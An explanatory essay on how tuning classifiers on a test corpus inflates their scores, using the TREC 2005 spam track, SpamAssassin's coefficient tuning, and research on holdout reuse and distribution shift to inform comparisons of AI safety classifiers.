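# Tuning a Classifier to One Benchmark: The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Tests and the Comparison of AI Safety Classifiers

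## Spam filters, safety classifiers and how their errors are measured

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam, which is unwanted mail that strangers send indiscriminately, and ham, which is legitimate mail. A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, labels the prompts that people give a language model, or the model's responses, as harmful or harmless. Developers tune both kinds of program by choosing values for their adjustable numbers that do well on a corpus, a fixed collection of messages or prompts that people have already labelled. They also compare rival programs by their scores on a corpus, sometimes the same one they used for tuning.

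If system A's developers tuned it to a corpus and system B's developers did not tune theirs, A's better score on that corpus may not show which of the two to install.

Cormack and Lynam, two computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran into this problem in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* when they compared two earlier studies of the same 6,034 public emails. Zhang and colleagues had adjusted thresholds and other settings to get the best result on that collection, while Holden had run fourteen open-source filters without adjusting them. On a measure that counts each lost legitimate message as nine errors, and on which higher is better, the best of Zhang's methods reached about 15.2 and SpamBayes, one of Holden's filters, reached 12.9. Cormack and Lynam warned that the unadjusted filters were at "considerable disadvantage". The published figures don't show whether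 Zhang's method was really better or whether SpamBayes would have caught up with a little adjustment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Defense sponsor the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that has provided shared large-scale tests of text-retrieval methods since 1992, according to NIST's *About TREC*. Its 2005 spam track is a useful case because the same filters ran on one public collection of mail and on three private ones that the organisers did not hand out, as Cormack and Lynam reported in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*.

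### How a scoring classifier works

A simple spam filter might have three rules. The first adds 2.0 points if the message contains an unsubscribe link. The second adds 1.5 points if the sender's address mixes letters and digits. The third subtracts 3.0 points if the recipient has written to that address before. The properties the rules check for are called features, and the points are called coefficients (often also weights, or scores by SpamAssassin's developers). The filter adds up the points and sends the message to the spam folder if the total is above a threshold, here 3.0.

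| Message | Features present | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ham: reply from a colleague | known address | −3.0 |
| Ham: bulletin from a club the recipient has written to | removal link, known address | −1.0 |
| Ham: note from a new neighbour | none | 0 |
| Ham: first issue of a newsletter | removal link | 2.0 |
| Spam: short advertisement | digits in address | 1.5 |
| Spam: three longer advertisements | removal link, digits in address | 3.5 each |

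With the threshold at 3.0, the filter catches three of the four spam messages and misclassifies no ham. At 1.0, it catches all four but also sends the newsletter to the spam folder.

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, is a much bigger version of this. It had about 600 rules in 2002, according to a SpamAssassin presentation. It also has a learning component that uses earlier mail to estimate how likely a message is to be spam, then adds points to the total or subtracts them based on that estimate. The default threshold is 5, according to its manual. The developers call this setting quite aggressive and suitable for a single user, and they recommend something like 8 or 10 for internet providers.

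A modern safety classifier uses a neural network that learns numerical features of the text during training, rather than features written by hand. The network's last layer typically multiplies these features by coefficients, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Other safety classifiers are language models that answer with a word such as "unsafe", and the probability of that word can serve as the score. As in the three-rule filter, somebody then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and any prompt that scores above it counts as harmful. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets more harmful ones through.

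### Training, tuning and testing

Training uses labelled examples to set most of a classifier's internal numbers. These are word statistics in a learning spam filter and network coefficients, often billions of them, in a language model. In tuning, a developer then tries several thresholds, settings or sets of coefficients and keeps whichever does best on some corpus. Testing measures the classifier's errors without changing the classifier.

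The table shows why each activity needs data of its own. A developer who notices the missed short advertisement could raise the coefficient for digits in the address from 1.5 to 3.5. The short advertisement would then total 3.5, the longer ones 5.5, and the ham totals would stay where they were. The filter would make no mistakes at all on the eight messages. It would also put the first email from any new acquaintance with a birth year in their address straight into the spam folder. No ham of that sort is among the eight, so no score computed from the eight can reveal the damage. Fresh mail from the same inbox might. (SpamAssassin's developers guarded against this particular blunder with a principle that no one rule alone can mark a message as spam.)

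Tuning a threshold on training data works poorly for much the same reason. A classifier that stored its training messages would sort them perfectly, however badly it sorted new mail, so a threshold chosen on those messages would reflect a separation between ham and spam that does not exist in other mail.

Many spam filters keep learning while in use, which complicates testing. The TREC software therefore presented messages one at a time in chronological order. After the filter gave its verdict and score for a message, the software disclosed the correct label from the gold standard, the set of human-checked labels that a test treats as true. This let the filter learn from every message while ensuring that it judged each one before receiving its label.

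### Two error rates and a movable threshold

TREC's two basic measures are the ham misclassification rate (hm%), the share of all ham that the filter puts in the spam folder, and the spam misclassification rate (sm%), the share of all spam that it lets into the inbox. The counterparts for a safety classifier are the share of harmless prompts it flags and the share of harmful prompts it misses.

Filing a legitimate message (ham) as spam usually does more harm than letting a spam message through, but how much more depends on the message and on whether the user ever looks in the spam folder. Cormack and Lynam compared the two error rates to a car's deaths per 100 million kilometres and its litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. A manufacturer should want both figures low, but adding them together makes no sense.

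A filter can't be judged well by one error rate alone, because moving its threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. On the public TREC mail, the open-source filter Bogofilter lost 0.01% of ham (hm%) and let through 10.47% of spam (sm%), while a version of CRM114, another open-source filter, lost 2.56% of ham and let through 0.15% of spam. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) found that hm% and sm% ranked the filters in nearly opposite orders.

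A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve lets an evaluator compare filters independently of their chosen thresholds. The evaluator records the score of every message, tries every possible threshold and plots the resulting pairs of error rates. For one entry from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, the curve on the public mail passes through an sm% of 9.89 at an hm% of 0.01, and an sm% of 1.78 at an hm% of 0.1. A filter whose curve is better everywhere is the better filter for any user, but if two curves cross, the choice depends on how much ham the user is willing to lose.

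The area under the curve, ROCA, summarizes the curve in one number. TREC reported one minus this area as a percentage, written (1-ROCA)%. This is the chance that a random ham gets a higher spam score than a random spam, so lower is better. The eight messages in the table make sixteen pairs of one ham and one spam. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the newsletter at 2.0 and the short advertisement at 1.5, so (1-ROCA)% is 1/16, or 6.25%, at any threshold. The Slovenian filter's figure on the public mail was 0.019%, or about one pair in five thousand.

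However, the area also covers thresholds nobody would use. In their study of one man's mail, Cormack and Lynam ran SpamAssassin in its standard form and in a form that learned from its own verdicts. At the default threshold, the standard form lost less ham (0.07% against 0.11%) and let through less spam (7.49% against 8.11%). But its (1-ROCA)% was worse, 1.00 against 0.82, because it performed worse at thresholds where a filter loses a lot of ham.

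TREC's other summary figure, the logistic average misclassification rate or lam%, does use the filter's actual verdicts. It averages hm% and sm% on the scale of log-odds:

lam% = logit⁻¹( (logit(hm%) + logit(sm%)) / 2 ), where logit(x) = ln( x / (100% − x) )

The Slovenian filter had an hm% of 0.38 and an sm% of 1.24 over all four mail collections combined. The odds of misclassifying a ham message were 0.38/99.62, or 0.00381, with a natural logarithm of −5.57. The odds of misclassifying a spam message were 1.24/98.76, or 0.01256, with a logarithm of −4.38. The average of the two logarithms is −4.97, which corresponds to odds of 0.0069, or a lam% of about 0.69. The ordinary average of the two percentages is 0.81.

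Halving the odds of either error improves lam% by the same amount, so Cormack and Lynam held that it assumes nothing about which error matters more. But treating equal ratios as equal improvements still sets a trade-off between the two errors, and at the extremes that trade-off is strange. On the smallest private mailbox, Bogofilter misfiled no ham but let through 73% of the spam, for a lam% of 1.15. The Slovenian filter misfiled ten of the 6,231 ham messages and let through 12% of the spam, but its lam% was worse, at 1.44.

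The ranking of two filters can therefore depend on which summary measure is used. On the public mail, Bogofilter did better than the CRM114 version on lam% (0.30 against 0.63) and slightly worse on (1-ROCA)% (0.048 against 0.042). Cormack considered each measure a reasonable estimate of overall performance, but none a definitive way to pick the best filter.

Good filters lose very few ham messages, so their ham error rates are based on small counts. In the single-user study, SpamAssassin lost 6 of the 9,038 ham messages when it received the correct label after every message. This gives an hm% of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.14. The calculation treats the mail as a random sample from a larger population of similar mail, so the interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not account for settings chosen by looking at the same messages, or for a user whose mail is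 different.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter classifies correctly, is the most familiar measure, but TREC chose not to report it. Accuracy gives the same weight to blocking a job offer as to letting an advertisement through. It also depends on the mix of mail. One TREC entry let through every spam message in a mailbox that was 89% legitimate mail, and its accuracy there would still have been about 89%.

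The objection most relevant to tuning is that the threshold with the highest accuracy can lose far more ham. In the single-user study, SpamAssassin at its default threshold misclassified 1.24% of all mail, which was 6 ham messages and 605 spam messages. Cormack and Lynam then calculated the results at the threshold with the highest accuracy on that same mail. The overall error rate fell to 0.69%, but hm% rose from 0.07 to 1.62, or from 6 lost messages to roughly 146. More than four fifths of this man's mail was spam, so catching slightly more of it could lower the overall error rate even when much more ham was lost. All ten filter configurations in the calculation would have lost an unacceptable amount of ham with thresholds set this way.

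Some researchers tried to improve accuracy as a measure by counting each misclassified legitimate email as 9 errors, or as 999. Another researcher, Hidalgo, objected that no evidence supported either number.

Research on safety classifiers mostly uses a different set of measures, which comes from information retrieval. It treats the harmful prompts (or the spam) as the items to find. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, which is the same thing as 100% minus sm%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

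F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With its original coefficients and a threshold of 3.0, the three-rule filter flags three messages, all of them spam. Precision is 100%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.86. With the threshold at 1.0, it flags five messages, four of them spam, so precision is 80%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.89. Accuracy is seven out of eight in both cases. A developer who tuned the threshold for F1 would choose 1.0, and the filter would flag the newsletter as spam. That is probably the wrong choice for email. It could be the right one for a safety classifier if missing a harmful prompt is worse than blocking a harmless one, but the F1 formula does not account for how serious each kind of error is.

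Precision, and therefore F1, also changes with the proportion of harmful items in the corpus, even if both error rates stay the same. Cormack and Lynam concluded that precision and recall, as a pair, have the same essential defect as accuracy. They still thought precision was very useful for predicting how well a filter will work in a particular inbox, and recommended calculating it afterwards from separately measured error rates and the inbox's actual ratio of ham to spam.

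## What statistical theory says about tuning on the test corpus

The three-rule filter's perfect score depended on none of its eight messages happening to come from a legitimate sender with digits in their address. More mail from the same inbox could reveal this weakness, but not if the inbox belonged to a company where every address is a first name and a surname, and the filter was then used at a university where students' addresses contain enrolment numbers.

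Adaptive overfitting is a gain in test score that comes from fitting chance features of the particular test examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the test examples and the source of the examples a filter classifies in use.

### The best of k equally good settings

Suppose a developer tries k settings of a filter and, unknown to the developer, all of them have the same true error rate p. (The true rate is what the filter would show on an endless supply of mail from the same source.) Tuning can achieve nothing here. But on a corpus of n messages the measured rates will scatter around p by chance, with a standard error of

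σ = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The scatter is roughly normal, or bell-shaped, as long as there are a few dozen errors to count. Setting i therefore scores p + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer keeps the setting with the lowest score. If the settings' chance errors are independent of one another, that lowest score will on average be

p − σ·m(k)

where m(k) is the average value of the largest of k such random numbers. It is 1.54 for ten settings, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

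A short argument shows why m(k) grows so slowly. For any positive t, and writing E for an average,

e^(t·m(k)) ≤ E[ e^(t·max Zᵢ) ] ≤ E[ e^(tZ₁) ] + … + E[ e^(tZₖ) ] = k·e^(t²/2)

The left inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The middle one holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives m(k) ≤ ln(k)/t + t/2, and choosing t = √(2 ln k) gives m(k) ≤ √(2 ln k).

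If 100 independent settings all have a true error rate of 1%, the standard error on a corpus of 5,000 messages is 0.14 percentage points, and the best setting will show an error rate of about 0.65%. The developer would report about a third fewer errors, but the improvement would disappear on new mail. With 170,000 messages, the standard error is only 0.024 points, and the best setting will show about 0.94%. The false improvement is inversely proportional to the square root of the corpus size, so 34 times as many messages cut it to about a sixth.

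Tuning inflates the score less when the settings' chance errors are correlated. Thresholds of 4.9 and 5.0 misclassify almost the same messages, so chance moves their scores together and the developer gains little by choosing between them. If the chance errors of every pair of settings have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the shared part of the error moves all the scores equally. With ρ at 0.9, the best of 100 settings on 5,000 messages has a measured error rate of about 0.89% rather than 0.65%. Real settings also differ in quality, so a tuned score usually reflects both real improvement and luck.

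The problem is much worse on small test sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a puzzle contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent entries could each truly solve half of such tasks, the luckiest would score about 69%. The real entries were neither independent nor equally good, so this calculation illustrates the risk but doesn't estimate what happened.

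### Why a bigger corpus does not cure distribution shift

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between an old test score and a new one into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S is the error rate on the old test examples, and L_D is the true error rate on the distribution they were drawn from. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test. The difference L_S − L_D includes any adaptive overfitting, L_D − L_D′ is the effect of distribution shift, and L_D′ − L_S′ is ordinary sampling error in the new test.

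If the filter misclassifies 1% of the company's mail and 3% of the university's, L_D − L_D′ is −2 percentage points. This difference does not depend on the corpus size n, so a larger company corpus gives a more exact estimate of the 1% but not of the 3%.

Tuning on that larger corpus can even make the filter less accurate on the university's mail. With no digits in any legitimate address across 170,000 company messages, tuning would favor a high coefficient on digits. The improvement would carry over to new company mail, so it would not count as adaptive overfitting. Only examples from another source can reveal the lost accuracy, which is the reason for testing safety classifiers by leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

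### When a ranking survives

An inflated score does not necessarily change which filter looks best. Suppose the true error rate is 1.1% for filter A and 1.0% for filter B, and each filter has 100 independent, equally good settings to choose from.

| Who tunes on the test corpus | A's average score | B's average score | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.10% | 1.00% | B |
| Both, on 5,000 messages | 0.73% | 0.65% | B |
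| Only A's developers, on 5,000 messages | 0.73% | 1.00% | A |
| Only A's developers, on 170,000 messages | 1.04% | 1.00% | B |

When both filters gain about equally, B stays ahead. When only A's developers tune on the small corpus, A looks better by more than a quarter of a point although it is really worse by a tenth. (These are averages. On 5,000 messages, chance alone can easily reverse a gap of a tenth of a point in a single test.)

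The comparison of Zhang's adjusted methods with Holden's unadjusted filters was lopsided in this way, though some of the gain from adjustment may have been real.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to study what happens when all models are tuned on the test set and when only some are. They used five benchmarks, with eight types of model for each. For every type, they tried 30 random settings on each of 30 random splits of the data, and picked the best setting using either the test set or a separate validation set. Picking on the test set gave a detectable advantage for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and on four of the benchmarks, trying three settings was enough to produce it. It is therefore unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned elsewhere. But the advantage was small compared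 with the variation between data splits, and the ranking barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. Each model had the same number of tries and each benchmark's data came from a single pool, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one team tries many more settings than another, or when the source of the data changes.

An older study, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), found that the same tuning procedure can inflate the scores of rival methods by different amounts. It examined a common shortcut on 13 standard datasets, most of which came with 100 random splits into training and test data. Researchers would tune on the first five splits and use the median settings for all of them, instead of tuning afresh on each. Some test examples had therefore already been used for tuning.

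On the dataset called heart, tuning afresh gave error rates of 16.67% for a Gaussian process classifier and 16.73% for kernel ridge regression, two standard methods. The shortcut gave 16.40% and 15.72%, which put kernel ridge regression ahead. When only kernel ridge regression used the shortcut, it outperformed two other methods by a statistically significant margin across the 13 datasets, although all three performed about equally well under fresh tuning. Reusing test data explains only part of this improvement. The shortcut also lowered the error rate in a simulation with no overlap between tuning and test data, because the median of five tuning results varies less than a single result. A user who tunes once, on one dataset, won't get that benefit.

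Cawley and Talbot also measured the effect of a more direct kind of reuse, in which they tuned just two settings on a whole dataset before dividing it up to measure the error. The measured error was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. Their remedy is to repeat the tuning inside each training portion, so that no test example influences the settings used on it. This gives a fair estimate of how the classifier and its tuning procedure perform together, provided the dataset is representative of what the classifier will meet.

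I expect the even-handed 2026 result to hold best when rivals use the same tuning method and number of tries. Cawley and Talbot's result probably matters more when the tuning methods differ and the datasets are small. Several of their datasets had 200 training examples or fewer.

Distribution shift can also leave a ranking unchanged, but no general theorem guarantees this. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compared image classifiers for capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. Whether the ranking on the Kvasir dataset carried over depended on which outside dataset was used. One model ranked eighth on Kvasir and second on Galar, an outside dataset.

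### Limiting what a test set reveals

The best-of-k calculation assumes that the developer chose all the settings in advance. Developers who use each score to design the next attempt can inflate the result far more.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (test examples kept out of training). Each example had 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They selected 500 features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined them into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set. The best of 10,000 classifiers fixed in advance would have scored only about 52%.

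Their remedy, the reusable holdout, lets the analyst use the holdout set only through a program. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a small, slightly randomised tolerance, the program returns the training figure, and the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout examples. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. Once it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

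With high probability, every answer before that point is within a chosen distance τ of the truth, however the analyst arrived at the questions. For m questions and a budget of B, the required number of holdout examples grows roughly as ln(m)·√B / τ². An analyst can therefore ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them draw on the budget. The proof assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from the source of interest and that the analyst sees them only through the program.

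Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, require a contest leaderboard to be accurate only about the best entry so far, rather than about every entry. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old one. If that amount is one percentage point, the published best can improve only about a hundred times, no matter how many entries arrive, so the feedback can influence contestants in relatively few ways.

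For k entries and n test examples, the best score the Ladder publishes is, with high probability, within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as √(k/n). An attacker can produce this error by submitting random labels, keeping the submissions that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The Ladder also assumes independent examples from one source, but it places no limit on how contestants choose their entries.

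The worst-case guarantee is too weak to be much use for a good spam filter. Leaving constants aside, 100 entries and 5,000 messages give a margin of about 14 percentage points, while the filter's error rate may be 1%. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported that the original Ladder can overfit severely on small samples. Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout can protect a corpus when developers have its messages and labels on their own computers.

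### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle contests

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each, following the original instructions as closely as they could, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

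Luck from picking the best of many models is far too small to explain the ImageNet drop. The original test used 50,000 images, so even the best of a million equally good models, all fixed in advance, would have gained less than one point. Reusing test scores could in principle have added more, but later models' gains carried over to new images. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If those gains had come from accidents of the old images, much of the improvement should have disappeared on the new ones.

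The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the former leader came third and the former number four came first, but their new accuracies were both 72.2% when rounded to one decimal place. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites this study as evidence that models drop in rank under a modest shift, but the study found nearly the opposite.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy mostly to distribution shift, and they had direct evidence that small choices in building a test set affect accuracy. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many human labellers had to agree that an image showed the object. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original test set to 2.1 points above it. They could not rule out a loss from adaptive overfitting that was equal for all models, but an equal loss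 would not change the models' ranking.

Contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, allow a test that mostly avoids distribution shift. Kaggle usually divides the test examples at random into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little adaptive overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two percentage points in either direction, and these differences were spread evenly around zero. The five contests with larger gaps had a non-random split, a tiny test set or, in one case, data from only seven people. Among the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, the gap was about one point at most.

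One point is small when the best entries are 55% accurate, but competing spam filters differ by fractions of a point. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Even with 10,000 messages, the best of 100 independent settings, each with a true error rate of 1%, would have a measured error rate of about 0.75%, a quarter below its true rate.

The Kaggle study is weaker evidence about how entries rank. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites it for the claim that public rankings predicted private ones, but Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse rank changes because close entries swap places by chance. Individual teams can fall in rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which Lubos Motl's team adjusted its parameters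 semi-automatically to raise its public score, then dropped from first place to eighth on the private data.

### Why reuse has done less harm than the worst case

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are unknowingly imitating the Ladder. Recht and colleagues raised another possibility, that standard training methods produce only a narrow range of models, so developers have fewer ways to exploit a test set than the theory allows. Their own results did not support one explanation over the other.

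Another explanation, the number of possible labels, is less reassuring for spam filters. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews work showing that having more possible labels limits the bias from reusing a test set. An ImageNet model's error leaves 999 other possible labels, but a spam filter's error reveals the correct label because there are only two. The same is true of safety classifiers that only separate harmful from harmless.

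*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) addresses the complaint that researchers gradually overfit to benchmarks, and concludes that rankings of models, more than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. This conclusion fits the ImageNet result well, but it does not help a buyer who needs to know how much legitimate mail a filter will lose.

The Ladder explanation is also weaker when a benchmark reports many measures, because an entry can be the best in many different ways. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that for a fixed number of measures, the necessary test-set size grows with log k, where k is the number of entries. If the number of measures grows in proportion to log k, the necessary size grows with √k. For a million entries, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

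Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to choose which ones to merge. When the benchmark gave feedback on each task separately, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials on average. When it revealed only new records in the overall score, the figure was 49%. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

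## How SpamAssassin's coefficients were tuned, and a test on other people's mail

SpamAssassin's developers tuned hundreds of coefficients on a single corpus, though they were not trying to beat a benchmark. They collected as much hand-sorted mail as they could and used software to search for the coefficients that misclassified the least of it. Every installation that kept the default settings would use those coefficients.

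SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes the procedure for version 3.1.0, which used about a million messages from around 15 volunteers, including the developers. The volunteers sorted their own mail into ham and spam, ran all the rules over it and sent in logs of which rules each message had triggered. They did not have to send the messages themselves. Developers occasionally checked the logs for obvious mistakes but described the arrangement as "largely a trust system". Once the software had produced new coefficients, the developers posted them for comments and a vote.

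SpamAssassin needed four sets of coefficients because some users switch off its Bayesian learning component, its network tests (which look up senders and links in online blacklists), or both. A rule that adds little when a blacklist catches the same message can matter a lot when the network tests are off.

The software had to choose coefficients within limits, which reduced how closely they could fit chance features of the corpus. Version 3.2.0 had 590 adjustable rules and 70 fixed ones, according to a draft on SpamAssassin's wiki. A rule meant to catch spam could not get a negative coefficient, because spammers would soon learn to trigger it on purpose. No rule could get more than 5 points, and rules that indicated spam less reliably had lower maximums. Rules that fired on fewer than 0.01% of messages got zero, because there was too little data to estimate their value.

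### The genetic algorithm

The first search method was a genetic algorithm. It keeps a set of complete lists of coefficients and gives each list a penalty for the messages it misclassifies. It then replaces some lists with new ones, made by mixing good lists and changing a few numbers at random, and repeats this for many rounds.

Matt Sergeant, a SpamAssassin developer at the mail-scanning company MessageLabs, showed one such run in his 2003 talk *Internet Level Spam Detection and SpamAssassin 2.50*. The program was setting coefficients for 1,015 rules using 7,011 messages. It kept a population of 50 lists of coefficients and replaced 33 of them each round. By round 300, the best list's penalty had fallen from 2,179 to 709. In a summary printed during the run, 13 of 3,281 ham messages and 349 of 3,730 spam messages were misclassified. Each misclassified ham message added about 58 points to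 the penalty on average, compared with about 3 for each missed spam message, so the scoring strongly favored protecting ham.

That is one coefficient for every seven messages, and the error rates come from the tuning messages themselves.

### The perceptron, one update at a time

A genetic algorithm tries changes without first calculating which ones will help. Henry Stern, a doctoral student at Dalhousie University in Canada, wrote a replacement that calculates a direction for each change. In *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, Stern (2004) reported that his program took about 15 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, while the genetic algorithm needed several hours on a powerful one.

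Stern's program is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. It starts from a sum very similar to SpamAssassin's own:

f = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the message triggers rule i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and b is a constant called the bias. A logistic function then turns the sum into an output between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The target is 1 for spam and 0 for ham. The program compares the output with the target to get an error term, and uses it to adjust the weight of every rule that the message triggered:

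E = y(1 − y)(target − y)

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + learning rate × E / (number of rules triggered + 1)

By default it makes 15 passes through the training messages, in a new random order each time. It then converts the weights to SpamAssassin's coefficients:

coefficient = −threshold × weight / bias

The conversion works because the perceptron classifies a message as spam when f is above zero, which means the triggered weights add up to more than −b. Since b is negative, multiplying both sides of this inequality by threshold / (−b) gives SpamAssassin's test, which is whether the rescaled weights add up to more than the threshold.

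Suppose the bias is −2, the threshold is 5, and two rules have weights of 1.0 and 0.4. Their coefficients are 2.5 and 1.0. A spam message that triggers both has a total of 3.5, so SpamAssassin lets it through. With a learning rate of 2, the program makes these calculations when it reaches the message:

f = −2 + 1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6

y = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.354

E = 0.354 × 0.646 × (1 − 0.354) = 0.148

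change in each weight = 2 × 0.148 / (2 + 1) = 0.098

With the bias held fixed, the new weights of 1.098 and 0.498 correspond to coefficients of about 2.75 and 1.25, which raises the message's total from 3.5 to about 4.0. The total would pass 5 the fourth time the message was used in training, unless ham that triggers the same rules lowered the weights in between.

The factor y(1 − y) makes the program concentrate on borderline messages. For spam, the correction is largest when y is one third, which is very close to its value in the example. If the same filter gave a spam message a total of −10, then f would be −6 and the error term would be about 60 times smaller. A ham message that a volunteer had mislabelled as spam would therefore have little effect if everything about it looked legitimate. But the program also makes only small corrections for real spam that closely resembles ham.

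Another setting, the ham preference, controls how strongly training protects ham. The number of copies of each ham message in the training set is 1 plus the ham preference times the number of rules the message triggers. At the default preference of 2, a ham message that triggers three rules gets seven copies, and one that triggers none gets a single copy. This gives the most influence to the ham most at risk of ending up in the spam folder.

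### Which method later versions used

SpamAssassin's developers set its coefficients with the genetic algorithm up to version 3.0.0, then switched to the perceptron, and returned to the genetic algorithm in 2007. Their discussion in SpamAssassin's *3.2.0 rescoring* records the return. SpamAssassin's wiki is out of date and still says that versions after 3.0.0 use the perceptron.

The perceptron had started to give many rules either zero or the highest coefficient allowed. One rule that fired on almost 15% of spam and no ham got zero. Bugs in the surrounding scripts caused some of this, but the problem persisted after the developers fixed them. On mail held back for testing, with the Bayesian component on and the network tests off, the perceptron's best result was a ham error rate of 0.12% and a spam error rate of 5.51%. The genetic algorithm got 0.08% and 3.29%. With both the Bayesian component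 and the network tests on, the spam error rates were 1.70% for the perceptron and 1.24% for the genetic algorithm.

The developer running the comparison tried many perceptron settings and looked at the test results each time, which should have favoured the perceptron. The genetic algorithm still won without manual tuning, though one run took eight hours. The test included about 119,000 spam messages, so a gap of two percentage points cannot be due to chance.

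The genetic algorithm also set the coefficients for version 3.3.0, released in 2010, and SpamAssassin's *generate-new-scores*, a script from 2019, still runs it. SpamAssassin therefore used the perceptron only for versions 3.0 and 3.1.

Developers changed coefficients from either program when the values made no sense to them. In 2007 the genetic algorithm gave mail servers on the "low" trust level of a whitelist more credit (−0.698 points) than those on the "medium" level (−0.498). Someone involved with the whitelist objected, and the developer in charge agreed that setting the numbers by hand might be better.

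### Validation on the same people's mail

The developers used ten-fold cross-validation to check their coefficients on messages they had not tuned on. They divided the mail into ten parts, tuned on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, ran such a test on the genetic algorithm in January 2004 to compare it with the perceptron. *10-Fold Cross Validation* (Mason, 2004) reports that each part contained about 2,100 ham and 2,126 spam messages, and that the whole run took four days. His figures work out to 6 to 14 lost ham messages and 82 to 121 missed spam messages per part. The ham error rate ranged from about 0.3% to 0.7%, even though the method and the source of the mail were the same for every part.

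SpamAssassin's *Running the Perceptron to generate scores* uses cross-validation to choose the ham preference, the threshold and the number of passes, with a statistical test to compare configurations. The final run tunes on a random 90% of the mail and tests on the remaining 10%. For the genetic algorithm, *Running the GA to generate scores* tells developers to compare the error rates on the two parts, which should agree to within a few tenths of a percentage point. It describes this as a check that the messages are "diverse enough to avoid overfitting".

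A few tenths of a percentage point is a generous allowance for ham. The filter could misclassify 0.08% of ham in the tuning part and 0.38% in the test part, almost five times the rate, and still pass.

A more basic limitation is that a random split can't detect distribution shift. SpamAssassin's splitting program takes messages evenly from all the contributors, so the same people's mail ends up in both parts. Comparing results on the two parts can detect overfitting to the tuning messages, but a rule that happens to work well for these 15 people and badly for everyone else will work well in both.

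The random split also mixes old and new messages. Spammers send near-copies of one advertisement to many people, so it can put some of the copies in the tuning part and others in the test part. One developer who had removed exact duplicates from his own mail found that many very similar messages remained. A test like this makes spam look easier to catch than it will be next month, when the advertisements have changed.

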